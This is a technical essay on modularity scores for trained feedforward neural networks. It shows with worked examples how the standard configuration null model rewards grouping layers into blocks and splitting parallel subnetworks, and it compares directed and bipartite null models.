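# Null models for measuring modularity in layered feedforward networks

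## Modularity scores, null models and layered networks

Modularity measures how well a network divides into modules, which are groups of nodes with many connections within each group and few between groups. Newman and Girvan proposed it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* as an objective way to choose how many groups to divide a network into. Researchers have since extended its use from social and biological networks to artificial neural networks, where a module might be a part that a person can study by itself. The score is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share that would fall there in a random network. This random network, called the null model, keeps chosen features of the real network and randomizes the rest.

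In a neural network the comparison can mislead. For example, a network with four layers of equal width, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer at the same weight, has no parallel parts. If we split it lengthwise into two halves, the usual modularity score is exactly 0, the value for no structure beyond chance. But if we group the first two layers together and the last two together, the score rises to 1/6. This happens because the usual null model lets any two neurons connect, including two in the same layer or two at opposite ends of the network. A plain feedforward network has no such connections, so its layering alone looks like structure.

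### Turning a trained network into a graph

A neuron layer is a set of neurons at the same depth, with no connections among them. A weight layer is the set of connections between two adjacent neuron layers, represented by one weight matrix. A layered network is a feedforward network whose connections run only from one neuron layer to the next. For example, a layered network with two hidden layers has four neuron layers and three weight layers.

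*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical way to turn such a network into a graph. Each neuron, including inputs and outputs, becomes a node. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The graph omits biases and any neurons left with no connections after pruning (the deletion of small weights). In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the weight of an edge is the sum of the absolute values in the filter slice that links two channels.

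Some researchers also discard the sizes of the weights. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) starts from a graph that has an edge only where the absolute weight reaches a threshold. Whether or not it keeps the sizes, the graph omits the signs of the weights, so −2 and +2 look the same, and it doesn't show what the neurons do on real data. Modules in such a graph are defined by wiring alone, and they may or may not match modules in the engineer's sense of parts with their own jobs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also draws this distinction.

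A neuron's degree is the number of its connections, and its strength is the sum of their absolute weights. Both have an incoming and an outgoing part. Filan and colleagues, like many others, use "degree" to mean strength. A partition assigns every neuron to exactly one module.

The word "layer" causes confusion because in network science a multilayer network usually means several networks on shared nodes. *Multilayer Networks* (2013) includes a dictionary to reconcile the field's competing terms. In a multiplex network, as *MARS* (2026) defines it, each layer is a network on the same set of nodes or a subset of it, and edges between layers join only copies of the same node. For example, one layer might hold a town's family ties and another its workplace ties. Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks*, call the stacked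 networks slices. A neural network is nearly the reverse, since each neuron belongs to only one layer and every connection runs between layers. Software for "multilayer" community detection therefore takes input that is structured differently from a neural network.

### The score and its standard null

The general formula, in the form that Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, gives it, is

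$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over all the nodes. $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is none, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight expected between them under the null model. The module of node $i$ is $c_i$, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ equals 1 when the two nodes share a module and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a module contribute to the sum. The total weight of all edges is $m$. The sum includes each pair twice, as $(i,j)$ and as $(j,i)$, so the divisor is $2m$.

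Newman requires the sum of $P_{ij}$ over all pairs to equal the sum of $A_{ij}$, so a network treated as a single module scores zero. Beyond that, many choices of $P_{ij}$ are possible. He considers modularity's explicit null model a strength, because every method for finding communities relies on some assumption about what is unsurprising, and most leave it implicit in the algorithm.

The usual choice comes from cutting edges in half. Cut every edge of an unweighted graph at its midpoint, and the $m$ edges become $2m$ half-edges, of which node $i$ keeps $k_i$, its degree. Now rejoin the half-edges in pairs at random. Any one half-edge of node $i$ has $2m-1$ possible partners, and $k_j$ of them belong to node $j$. Node $i$ has $k_i$ such chances, so the expected number of edges between the two nodes is $k_i k_j/(2m-1)$. In a large network the 1 hardly matters, which leaves

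$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}$$

*Community detection in graphs* (2009) derives the same expression by drawing the two ends of each edge independently. This is the configuration model, the standard null from here on. For weighted graphs, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) keeps the formula but replaces degrees with strengths.

*Combinatorial approach to Modularity* (Radicchi, Lancichinetti and Ramasco, 2010) describes the random rejoining as a shuffled list. The list contains each node's name once for every edge it has. After shuffling, the first name is joined to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. The paper's example has six nodes with degrees 3, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the list has twelve entries and produces six edges. A node can be paired with itself, and the same pair can occur twice, so the standard null includes self-loops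 and double edges, though these are negligible when no node holds a large share of the connections.

A simpler null would give every pair of nodes the same chance of an edge, but Newman points out that its degrees would be very unlike those of most real networks, where a few nodes have very many connections. Keeping the degrees also prevents those nodes from inflating $Q$, as *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) notes. Betzel objects, however, that the standard null doesn't constrain connection length, so randomly rewiring a brain network produces far more long-distance connections than can fit in a skull. Most software still uses this null by default, often without offering an alternative. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) says more generally that the null should depend on the mechanisms that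 constrain where edges form. The architecture of a layered network is one such mechanism, because it strictly limits which nodes can connect.

Direction is one constraint that the formula can take in easily. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, consider a node with many outgoing and few incoming edges, and another node with the opposite. An edge from the first to the second is unremarkable, while an edge the other way is a surprise and should count for more. Their null cuts each directed edge into an outgoing and an incoming half and joins only unlike halves, so the expected number of edges from $j$ to $i$ is

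$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_i^{\text{in}}\,k_j^{\text{out}}}{m}$$

In the directed score, the prefactor of $Q$ becomes $1/m$ because each edge now appears once in the sum. One test used a random graph of 32 nodes in two groups of 16, distinguishable only because edges between the groups tended to point from the first to the second. The groups were not detected with the undirected score, but were recovered with the directed score, with only one node misplaced. Both formulas appear unchanged in *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026).

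### Six neurons by hand

Suppose a small network has inputs $x_1, x_2$, hidden neurons $h_1, h_2$ and outputs $y_1, y_2$. It has two chains, $x_1 \to h_1 \to y_1$ and $x_2 \to h_2 \to y_2$, and one connection between them, from $x_1$ to $h_2$. All five weights are 1, so $m = 5$.

| Neuron | Incoming | Outgoing | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
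| $h_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the standard null, the sum over pairs collapses into a sum over modules, which is much quicker to work with:

$$Q = \sum_c\left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $w_c$ is the weight inside module $c$ and $K_c$ is the total degree of its nodes. Make each chain a module. Each has two edges inside and a total degree of 5, so $Q = 4/5 - (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.3$. If the crossing connection had weight 0.1 instead of 1, the same partition would score about 0.48.

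Grouping by layers gives a lower score here. With inputs and hidden neurons in one module and outputs in the other, three of the five edges fall inside modules, the total degrees are 8 and 2, and $Q = 0.6 - 0.68 = -0.08$. No partition scores higher than the two chains. The graph is a tree, so dividing it into $g$ modules leaves at least $g-1$ edges between modules, and the squared terms sum to at least $1/g$. $Q$ is therefore at most $1 - (g-1)/5 - 1/g$, which peaks at 0.3 when $g = 2$.

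The standard null assigns expected edges to pairs of nodes that the architecture cannot connect. The pair $x_1, h_1$ adds $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ to the sum, while the pair $x_1, y_1$ subtracts 0.2, although a layered network cannot connect an input directly to an output two layers later. Counting self-loops, the null places 1.25 expected edges inside the first chain, of which only 0.6 lie on pairs that the architecture allows to connect. The directed null removes some of the impossible edges, such as those leading into an input, but it still places 0.4 expected edges from $x_1$ to $y_1$ and 0.4 from $h_1$ to $h_2$. Under the directed null, the two chains score 0.32.

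The approximation in $P_{ij}$ also matters in a graph this small. Radicchi and colleagues give the exact expected number of edges inside a module as $K_c(K_c-1)/\big(2(2m-1)\big)$. Replacing $K_c^2/4m$ with this expression gives the two chains a score of about 0.36, and the difference between the exact and approximate scores shrinks as networks grow.

### How the null shapes the modules

Researchers usually search for the partition with the highest $Q$, rather than scoring one chosen in advance. They then report that $Q$ as the network's modularity and the partition as its modules. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network, and researchers rely on heuristics.

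The most popular is the Louvain method of Blondel and colleagues. Every node starts as its own module. The algorithm visits the nodes one by one and moves each into whichever neighbouring module raises $Q$ most, if any does. When no single move helps, it merges each module into one large node and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph, until $Q$ stops rising. Moving a lone node $i$ into module $C$ changes the score by

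$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i K_C}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,C}$ is the weight between the node and the module. The second term comes entirely from the null. Take $h_2$ at the first step in the example above. It has one connection of weight 1 to each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y_2$, so the first term is the same for all three. Joining $x_1$ would gain 0.08 and joining either of the others 0.14, purely because $x_1$ has the higher degree. A different null would change those numbers, and with them possibly the modules.

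A high maximum of $Q$ needs careful interpretation even when the null suits the network. A search over many partitions finds some with positive $Q$ in random graphs too, which Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte list among modularity's known limits. Maximizing $Q$ can also miss small modules. The test graphs in the 2008 Louvain paper include a ring of 30 cliques, each of five fully interconnected nodes, with single edges between neighbouring cliques. The maximum of $Q$ merges the cliques in pairs, although the obvious partition has 30 modules. Each clique has total degree 22 and $m = 330$, so the expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques under the null is $22 \times 22/660 \approx 0.73$. The one actual edge exceeds this, so merging the two cliques raises $Q$.

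For the same reason, it helps to distinguish two uses of random networks, as Betzel does. The null model inside $Q$ determines what counts as a module during the search. A separate set of randomised networks, each scored in the same way as the real one, can then be used to test whether the result is unusual. Filan and colleagues ran the second kind of test, with a different clustering score, by comparing trained networks with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each weight matrix. Such a test can reveal an inflated score, but it doesn't change the modules the search found.

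### Two kinds of module in a layered network

Cohesive groups of neurons in a layered network can be of two kinds. A depth-spanning module runs through several layers alongside other such modules, like a parallel subnetwork. A block of layers consists of whole consecutive layers. The two chains in the example are depth-spanning modules, and the two halves of the fully connected network at the start are blocks of layers. $Q$ is a single number and does not distinguish the two kinds.

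People who look for modules in neural networks mostly want the first kind. Watanabe and colleagues built a test case from three small networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained one network of width 45 on the merged data. Their method recovered the three parallel parts without maximising modularity. They held that $Q$ "cannot be applied directly to layered neural networks", because neurons in the same layer never connect to each other. When they wanted a modularity score, they first built a new graph in which the weight of the link between two neurons is the number of neighbours they share.

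In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to navigate grid worlds, with a penalty on long connections that pushed the wiring into visibly separate strands, one for each axis of movement. The standard Louvain method cut those strands into pieces, and few of the modules it returned spanned the network's full depth. They attribute this to a conflict between layer-wise wiring and a null with "uniform connection probability". The standard null's probabilities actually depend on degree, but the diagnosis holds in a simple case. For two unconnected chains of six neurons, treating each chain as a module gives $Q = 0.5$, while cutting both chains in half gives a higher score of 0.55.

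How much all this matters has to be tested for each network. Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, studied networks without directed cycles, a class that includes every feedforward network. They warn that $Q$ may be large only because the null allows cycles and the graph has none. Yet in their data, mostly citation networks, the partitions found with the ordinary nulls scored nearly as well under a null that respected the order of the nodes. However, a paper can cite any earlier paper, while the connections in a layered network are far more restricted. For two adjacent neuron layers, *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (2007) gives a null with no expected edges inside either layer.

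## What the standard null gets wrong across several layers

The fully connected network with four neuron layers, which scored 1/6 despite having no modules, is small enough to analyze completely. Let each layer have $n$ neurons and every connection have weight 1, and call this network the stack.

### Where the expected connections fall

Each of the stack's three weight layers has $n^2$ connections, so $m = 3n^2$. Neurons in the two outer layers have degree $n$, and neurons in the two middle layers have degree $2n$. The four layers of neurons therefore have 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total degree.

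The undirected standard null places each end of a random connection independently, with these fractions as the probabilities of landing in each layer. A connection joins the first and second layers with probability 2 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/9, where the 2 allows for either end being in the first layer. The probability is 2/9 for the middle two layers and 1/9 for the last two, for a total of 4/9. The other 5/9 of the expected connections are between neurons that the architecture cannot connect.

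The directed null does worse, because 2/3 of its expected connections are impossible. Outgoing halves of connections exist only in the first three layers and incoming halves only in the last three, with each kind split equally among its three layers. Pairing them gives nine combinations of layers, each with probability 1/9, and only three of these lead from one layer to the next.

| Pairs of neurons | Real share | Undirected null | Directed null |
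|---|---|---|---|
| One layer forward | 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Same layer | 0 | 5/18 | 2/9 |
| Two or three layers apart | 0 | 5/18 | 1/3 |
| One layer backward | 0 | (no direction) | 1/9 |

Speidel and colleagues warned about nulls that allow cycles, but cycles account for only half of the directed null's impossible connections here. The other half run forward but skip at least one layer.

These shares don't depend on the layer width $n$, but the impossible share grows with depth. With $D \ge 2$ weight layers, it is $1 - 2(D-1)/D^2$ for the undirected null and $1 - 1/D$ for the directed one, or 88% and 94% at $D = 16$. With a single weight layer, the directed null has no impossible connections, while the undirected null still puts half of its connections between neurons in the same layer.

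The undirected null puts much of the expected weight on pairs of neurons that aren't connected, so every real connection looks stronger than chance would predict. The expected weight is 1/3 between a neuron in the first layer and one in the second, and 2/3 between a neuron in the second layer and one in the third, but the real weight is 1 in both cases.

### Modules from layering alone

Dividing the stack between its second and third layers keeps two of the three weight layers inside the blocks and gives each block half of the total degree, so $Q = 2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$. Under the null, half of all connections should cross the boundary, but only a third do. Most of the expected crossings (5/18 of all connections) would join layers that are not adjacent, so the blocks look separate mainly because they lack connections that the network could never have.

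With the directed null the same division scores $2/3 - 4/9 = 2/9$, so adding direction inflates the score further. This is an instance of a general rule. If $K_c^{\text{out}}$ and $K_c^{\text{in}}$ are the total outgoing and incoming degrees of module $c$, then for any partition of any directed network

$$Q_{\text{directed}} - Q_{\text{undirected}} = \sum_c\left(\frac{K_c^{\text{out}} - K_c^{\text{in}}}{2m}\right)^2$$

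The right-hand side cannot be negative. It is zero for a parallel subnetwork with no outside connections, because every connection in it leaves one member and enters another. It is positive for a block of layers at the input end, which has more outgoing than incoming connections, and for a block at the output end, which has the reverse. In a layered network, the directed null therefore gives blocks of layers a small bonus that isolated depth-spanning modules do not get. For whole-layer blocks in a uniform network, the bonus is $1/(2D^2)$, which soon becomes negligible as depth increases.

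Radicchi and colleagues point out that in the configuration model a group of nodes behaves like one "super node" with the group's total degree. Replacing each layer of the stack with one node and each weight layer with one edge gives a path of four nodes. Any division of the stack into whole layers has the same modularity as the matching division of this path. *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2023) gives the path's maximum modularity as 1/6.

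With only two weight layers, the undirected score cannot rise above 0. The first and third neuron layers both connect to every neuron of the second and to nothing else, so the network is a complete bipartite graph. *Modularity and Graph Expansion* (2023) shows that a graph's maximum score is zero exactly when at least $2\sqrt{e_1 e_2}$ edges leave every set of nodes, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the numbers of edges inside the set and outside it, and mentions that this yields a short proof for complete bipartite graphs. Suppose the set has a fraction $\alpha$ of the second-layer neurons and a fraction $\beta$ of all the others. The edges leaving it then make up a share $\alpha(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\alpha)$ of all edges. The product of these two terms equals the product of the shares inside and outside the set, so the condition is that the sum is at least twice the square root of the product of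 its terms, which is true for any two non-negative numbers.

McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting a single edge from a complete bipartite graph raises its maximum modularity above zero, unless one side has only one node. The effect is tiny. If $n$ is even, splitting every layer in half and deleting one connection between the halves gives a score of $1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of connections left. For layers of ten neurons, this is about 0.0025. The directed null gives 1/8 even with nothing deleted, when one module contains the inputs and half of the hidden layer and the other contains the rest.

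### Growth with depth

Cutting a path of $D$ edges into $g$ consecutive pieces removes $g-1$ edges. The squared degree terms add up to at least $1/g$, with equality when the pieces have equal total degree. So

$$Q \le 1 - \frac{g-1}{D} - \frac{1}{g}$$

The right-hand side is largest when $g$ is near $\sqrt{D}$, and at $g = \sqrt{D}$ it equals $1 - 2/\sqrt{D} + 1/D$. Whole layers cannot always be divided evenly, but this lowers the value only slightly.

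| Weight layers $D$ | Impossible share, undirected | Impossible share, directed | Highest undirected $Q$, whole-layer modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

These scores are high by the usual standards. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* describes a modularity above 0.3 to 0.4 as usually a clear sign of modules. A uniform network with eight weight layers exceeds that threshold even though it has no structure beyond its layers.

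The boundaries between the blocks mean very little. At $D = 16$ the best whole-layer division has blocks of 4, 4, 4 and 5 layers and scores 0.561. Moving the five-layer block one place earlier lowers the score by 0.004. Counting alone determines where the blocks begin and end, so when the Louvain method finds blocks in such a network, their boundaries are not evidence of separate stages of processing.

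A path is close to the most modular connected graph possible. McDiarmid and Skerman (2016), in *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs*, prove that no connected graph with $D$ edges can score above $1 - 2/\sqrt{D} + 1/D$, the score a perfectly even division of the path would reach. They also prove a lower bound that applies to layered networks with many different wirings. A graph with $m$ edges, highest degree $\Delta$ and treewidth $t$ (a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree) has a maximum score of at least $1 - 2\sqrt{(t+1)\Delta/m}$.

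In a layered network of width $n$, the treewidth is at most $2n-1$ and the highest degree at most $2n$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the possible connections exists, then $m = \rho D n^2$, and the bound becomes

$$Q_{\max} \ge 1 - \frac{4}{\sqrt{\rho D}}$$

This bound is loose, and it is useless until $\rho D$ exceeds 16, but it doesn't depend on which connections exist. For unweighted graphs at a fixed density, the maximum modularity therefore approaches 1 as depth increases, regardless of how training changed the wiring.

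So far the modules have consisted of whole layers, but a partition may also divide a layer. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call a graph a blow-up if it is made by replacing each node of a smaller graph with several independent copies. The stack is a blow-up of a path. Dividing a layer between two neighbouring blocks cuts no more connections than separating the blocks between layers. If a fraction $t$ of the layer joins the earlier block, then $1-t$ of the weight layer before it and $t$ of the weight layer after it cross the boundary, for a total of one weight layer. The division can therefore even out the blocks without cutting more connections. With four weight layers, halving the middle neuron layer raises the score from 7/32 to 1/4.

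With three weight layers it cannot help, and 1/6 is the true maximum. Suppose a module has fractions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of the four layers. Its contribution to the score is

$$\frac{ab + bc + cd}{3} - \frac{(a + 2b + 2c + d)^2}{36}$$

For given $a$ and $d$, this is largest at $b = a$ and $c = d$, where it equals $(a-d)^2/12$, which is at most $(a+d)/12$. The values of $a$ sum to 1 over all modules, and so do the values of $d$, so $Q$ is at most 2/12.

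The inflated score doesn't depend on full connectivity. McDiarmid and Skerman also study graphs made by keeping each edge of a larger graph with a fixed probability. As long as enough edges remain, the maximum score is very unlikely to drop by more than a small amount, so randomly pruning a deep stack leaves its score inflated.

Unequal layer widths can make the problem worse. A small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) might have layers of 100, 20, 20 and 100 neurons. Its middle weight layer has 400 of the 4,400 connections, so splitting the network there gives a modularity of $1 - 1/11 - 1/2 \approx 0.41$, compared with 1/6 for equal widths.

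### Parallel subnetworks cut crosswise

The same null can also break up modules that really exist, as happened with the two unconnected chains of six neurons. Those chains are the narrowest case of two wholly separate subnetworks of equal size, each fully connected from layer to layer. Treating each subnetwork as a module scores 1/2 at any width and depth. Now cut both subnetworks in half across their depth. With an odd number of weight layers, the cut goes through the middle one and removes $1/D$ of the connections. The four equal modules have an expected share of 1/4, so

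$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{D}$$

At $D = 3$ the crosswise cut scores 0.42, less than the correct division. From $D = 5$ upward, which includes the depth of the chains ($D = 5$), the crosswise cut scores higher, so even a perfect search for the highest score will reject the correct division. At $D = 15$ the crosswise cut scores 0.68, and cutting each subnetwork into three scores higher still, about 0.70.

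With $p$ equal and separate subnetworks, each cut into $g$ even pieces, the score is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{g-1}{D} - \frac{1}{pg}$$

Setting $p = 1$ recovers the stack. Going from $g = 1$ to $g = 2$ subtracts $1/D$ from modularity but reduces the expected weight by $1/(2p)$, so halving each subnetwork raises modularity when $D > 2p$. This happens from three weight layers for a single stack, which is where false modules first appeared, and from five for two subnetworks. With ten subnetworks, halving does not raise modularity up to a depth of 20, because each subnetwork is already a small share of the whole.

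Whether a subnetwork is split depends on the share of weight at the cut, and depth matters only because it usually makes that share smaller. Two subnetworks with three weight layers can also each be split at the middle layer if that layer has less than a quarter of the total weight and the weight on either side of it is equal. This may be relevant to the split modules that Soligo and colleagues observed, since their policy networks had only three weight layers and depth alone would not explain the cuts.

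### Why distance matters

Both errors arise because the null does not account for distance. Consider a block of neighbouring layers with a share $x$ of the total degree. Connections are short, so only those at the block's edges leave it, and nearly a share $x$ of the real connections lies inside. The expected share under the null is $x^2$, because both ends of a random connection would have to land in the block by chance. For small blocks $x^2$ is far below $x$, so cutting a long structure into pieces raises the score until the severed connections outweigh the gain. This happens whether the long structure is the whole network or one of several parallel parts. A null confined to adjacent layers does not have this effect, and in the uniform stack it gives every partition a score of exactly 0.

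Network scientists have known about this effect for some time. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral derived a maximum modularity of $1 - 2/\sqrt{S}$ for a one-dimensional lattice of $S$ nodes, which is built without modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy obtained the same expression for a ring of modules with $L$ links in total. They traced it to a scale built into modularity, which is highest when the ring has about $\sqrt{L}$ modules, regardless of their internal structure. In the stack, the number of weight layers takes the place of $L$.

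*Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) shows most directly, using trees, that a bottleneck between two parts is enough for a high modularity score, even if the parts are not dense inside. A tree has the fewest edges that can hold its nodes together, so no part of it is unusually dense. In one example, a regular tree grows for four generations, with 11 branches at the root and 10 at each later fork. Making each main branch a module gives $Q \approx 0.91$. Bagrow attributes such scores to modularity's "nonlocal null model", which assigns low probability to even a sparse connected group.

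Bagrow also checked whether a significance test would reject these modules. The test estimates how likely a module's least attached member would be to have so many links inside the module if its links were spread at random over the whole network. The Louvain method found modules in one regular tree, and about 91% of them passed. Like modularity, the test compares the tree with random links that ignore distance. Layered networks carry the same risk, because comparing one with degree-preserving random graphs would mostly confirm that it has layers.

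A block of neighbouring layers reflects real structure, since neighbouring layers are closer to each other than distant ones. Bagrow doesn't claim that the modules in trees are meaningless, and Guimerà and colleagues compare lattices to Europe's road network, whose modules roughly match countries. In a plain feedforward network, though, the architecture determines which layers are close before training begins, so the blocks don't show what training did to the weights.

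Maximising modularity can also split real communities that are long and thin. Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2011), in *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection*, joined five rings of 20 nodes by weak links, and maximising modularity returned eight modules. With two rings of 50 nodes, it returned ten. They explain this using a random walker, who moves at each step to a neighbour chosen in proportion to edge weight. Modularity equals the probability that the walker is in the same module after one step, minus the probability that two independent positions are in the same module. In the two-subnetwork example, a walker never leaves a whole subnetwork and leaves a half subnetwork in only one step out of $D$, so one step is too short to show that the halves belong together.

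Their remedy, called stability, lets the walker move for longer before checking whether it is in the module where it started. This recovered the five rings. It would also recover two subnetworks with no connections between them, because a walker eventually moves through the full depth of one but never reaches the other.

### Subnetworks that share connections

Trained networks rarely separate this cleanly. Suppose every neuron in a two-subnetwork model sends a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight to the other subnetwork. Dividing the network into its two subnetworks then scores $1/2 - \varepsilon$, while cutting it in half by depth scores $1/2 - 1/D$ for odd $D$. The division by depth therefore scores higher whenever $\varepsilon > 1/D$.

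When $D = 15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 80% of the weight stays inside the two subnetworks, which most people would call strongly modular. The correct division scores 0.30, but cutting each subnetwork into three scores about 0.53, and four blocks of four whole layers, which mix the two subnetworks completely, score 0.55. Because of the layering, the score favors false modules over the real ones.

A common adjustment is to multiply the null term by a resolution parameter, which favours larger modules when it is low and smaller ones when it is high. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that this adjustment merges small groups at low settings and splits large ones at high settings. In test networks with very unequal module sizes, no setting avoided both problems. Here, dividing the network into its two subnetworks or into two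 halves by depth gives two modules with equal total degree, so both divisions have the same null term at every setting. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/D$, no resolution parameter can rank the subnetworks above the halves.

Longer random walks don't solve this case either. The influence of a walker's starting subnetwork on its position fades at a rate of $2\varepsilon$, and the influence of its starting depth fades at a rate of $1 - \cos(\pi/D)$. Longer walks therefore favor the subnetworks over the blocks only if $2\varepsilon$ is the smaller rate. At $D = 15$ this requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 1.1%, a stricter limit than the 6.7% that ordinary modularity allows in the two-way comparison. Longer walks help when the subnetworks are almost separate, but with more sharing a walker crosses between them sooner than it travels from one end of the network to the other.

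## Bipartite modularity for two adjacent layers

A null model that excludes impossible connections is easiest to build for the weights between two adjacent layers, where the only impossible connections are those within a layer. Every connection joins a neuron in the earlier layer (a sender) to one in the later layer (a receiver), so the network is bipartite. Most of the methods below come from research on other bipartite networks, such as those linking films to their actors or flowers to the insects that pollinate them.

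### Barber's null

Michael Barber derived the most common null for such networks in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*. If we list the $p$ senders first and the $q$ receivers after them, the matrix of connections has four blocks:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & W \\ W^{\mathsf T} & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For a neural network, $W$ contains the absolute weights. Barber's null has the same two empty blocks for connections within a layer. As in the standard null, each node's expected degree equals its real degree, and the expected weight between two nodes in different layers is proportional to the product of their degrees.

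Let sender $i$ have degree $k_i$ and receiver $j$ have degree $d_j$, so that $P_{ij} = C k_i d_j$ for some constant $C$. The expected weights arriving at receiver $j$ must add up to $d_j$. The senders' degrees add up to $m$, so this sum is $C m d_j$, and $C$ must be $1/m$. Therefore

$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_i d_j}{m}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{k_i d_j}{m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

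Here $i$ runs over senders and $j$ over receivers, so each connection appears once. For weighted connections, strengths replace degrees.

The divisor in $P_{ij}$ is $m$, while the standard null has $2m$, so Barber's null places twice as much weight between a sender and a receiver. It places none within a layer. Erasing the diagonal blocks of the standard null without changing the divisor would leave only half of the network's weight in the null, and a network treated as a single module would score 1/2 instead of 0. With the correct divisor, a fully connected weight layer with equal weights has $P_{ij} = W_{ij}$ for every pair, and every partition scores 0.

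Leicht and Newman's directed null gives the same formula here, because senders have only outgoing connections and receivers only incoming ones.

### The gap from the standard score

Let $K_c$ be the total degree of module $c$'s senders and $D_c$ that of its receivers. Barber's score subtracts $K_c D_c/m^2$ from the module's share of the weight, and the standard score subtracts $\big((K_c + D_c)/2m\big)^2$. The earlier rule for directed and undirected scores therefore becomes

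$$Q_{\text{bipartite}} - Q_{\text{standard}} = \sum_c\left(\frac{K_c - D_c}{2m}\right)^2$$

With a single weight layer, the standard null model can therefore only understate the modularity of a given partition. In the deeper stack, however, it overstated the modularity of partitions that group layers into blocks.

The difference $K_c - D_c$ is the weight that the module's senders send to other modules minus the weight that its receivers get from other modules. The gap is zero when the two weights are equal for every module, as they are for completely separate modules. The standard null then places the right total weight inside each module, although it puts some of that weight within layers when it should all lie between them. The gap reaches its maximum of 1/2 when one module contains all the senders and another contains all the receivers.

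For an unbalanced example, take 15 senders and 15 receivers. The senders form a group A of 12 and a group B of 3, and the receivers form a group X of 3 and a group Y of 12. Each connection has the weight in this table:

| | To each neuron in X (3) | To each neuron in Y (12) |
|---|---|---|
| From each neuron in A (12) | 4 | 3 |
| From each neuron in B (3) | 0 | 4 |

Every neuron has strength 48, and $m = 720$. Let A and X be one module and B and Y the other. As shares of $m$, the sender totals are 0.8 and 0.2, the receiver totals are 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.4 of the weight lies inside the modules. Barber's score is $0.4 - (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.08$, and the standard score is $0.4 - (0.25 + 0.25) = -0.10$. X already receives all its weight from A, and B already sends all its weight to Y, so no other arrangement of the weight could raise either score, and modules with these totals can never have a positive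 score under the standard null.

The standard null can also give a worse partition a higher score. Suppose one module has 8 neurons from A, all of X, and 4 from Y, and the other has the rest. The standard score rises to about 0.03, although this partition separates neurons with identical connections. Barber's score falls from 0.08 to about 0.04.

With Barber's null model, placing identical neurons in different modules never increases the modularity score. Once the receivers are assigned to modules, a sender's contribution to the score depends only on its own connections and on the receivers in its module, so identical senders have the same best module. The standard null model also subtracts expected weight between senders, so splitting identical neurons across modules can increase the score.

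### How much the choice changes in practice

The two nulls often lead to similar modules on existing test networks. In *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, Arthur (2019) built networks with four planted modules, each with about 250 nodes of each kind, and searched them with the ordinary Louvain method and with a version that maximizes Barber's score. When the degrees followed a Poisson distribution, the two searches found partitions with essentially the same Barber score.

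However, these networks could not have shown much difference. Arthur gave each planted module the same total degree on both sides, and adding noise preserved the degrees, so the two scores agree exactly on the planted partition. Both searches also found partitions that scored higher than the planted one, often by splitting planted modules.

Lee (2021), in *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks*, varied the resolution parameter. One test network had three groups of 100 nodes on each side. The top groups on the two sides connected with probability 0.1, as did the bottom groups. Top and bottom groups connected to each other with probability 0.02, and the middle groups connected to every group with probability 0.06. Both nulls revealed the two planted modules, but Barber's did so over a wider range of settings. (Lee's text prints the divisor as $2m$, but the two modules appear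 at a setting of 0.65, which fits $m$. With $2m$, a single module would score higher up to a setting of about 1.4.)

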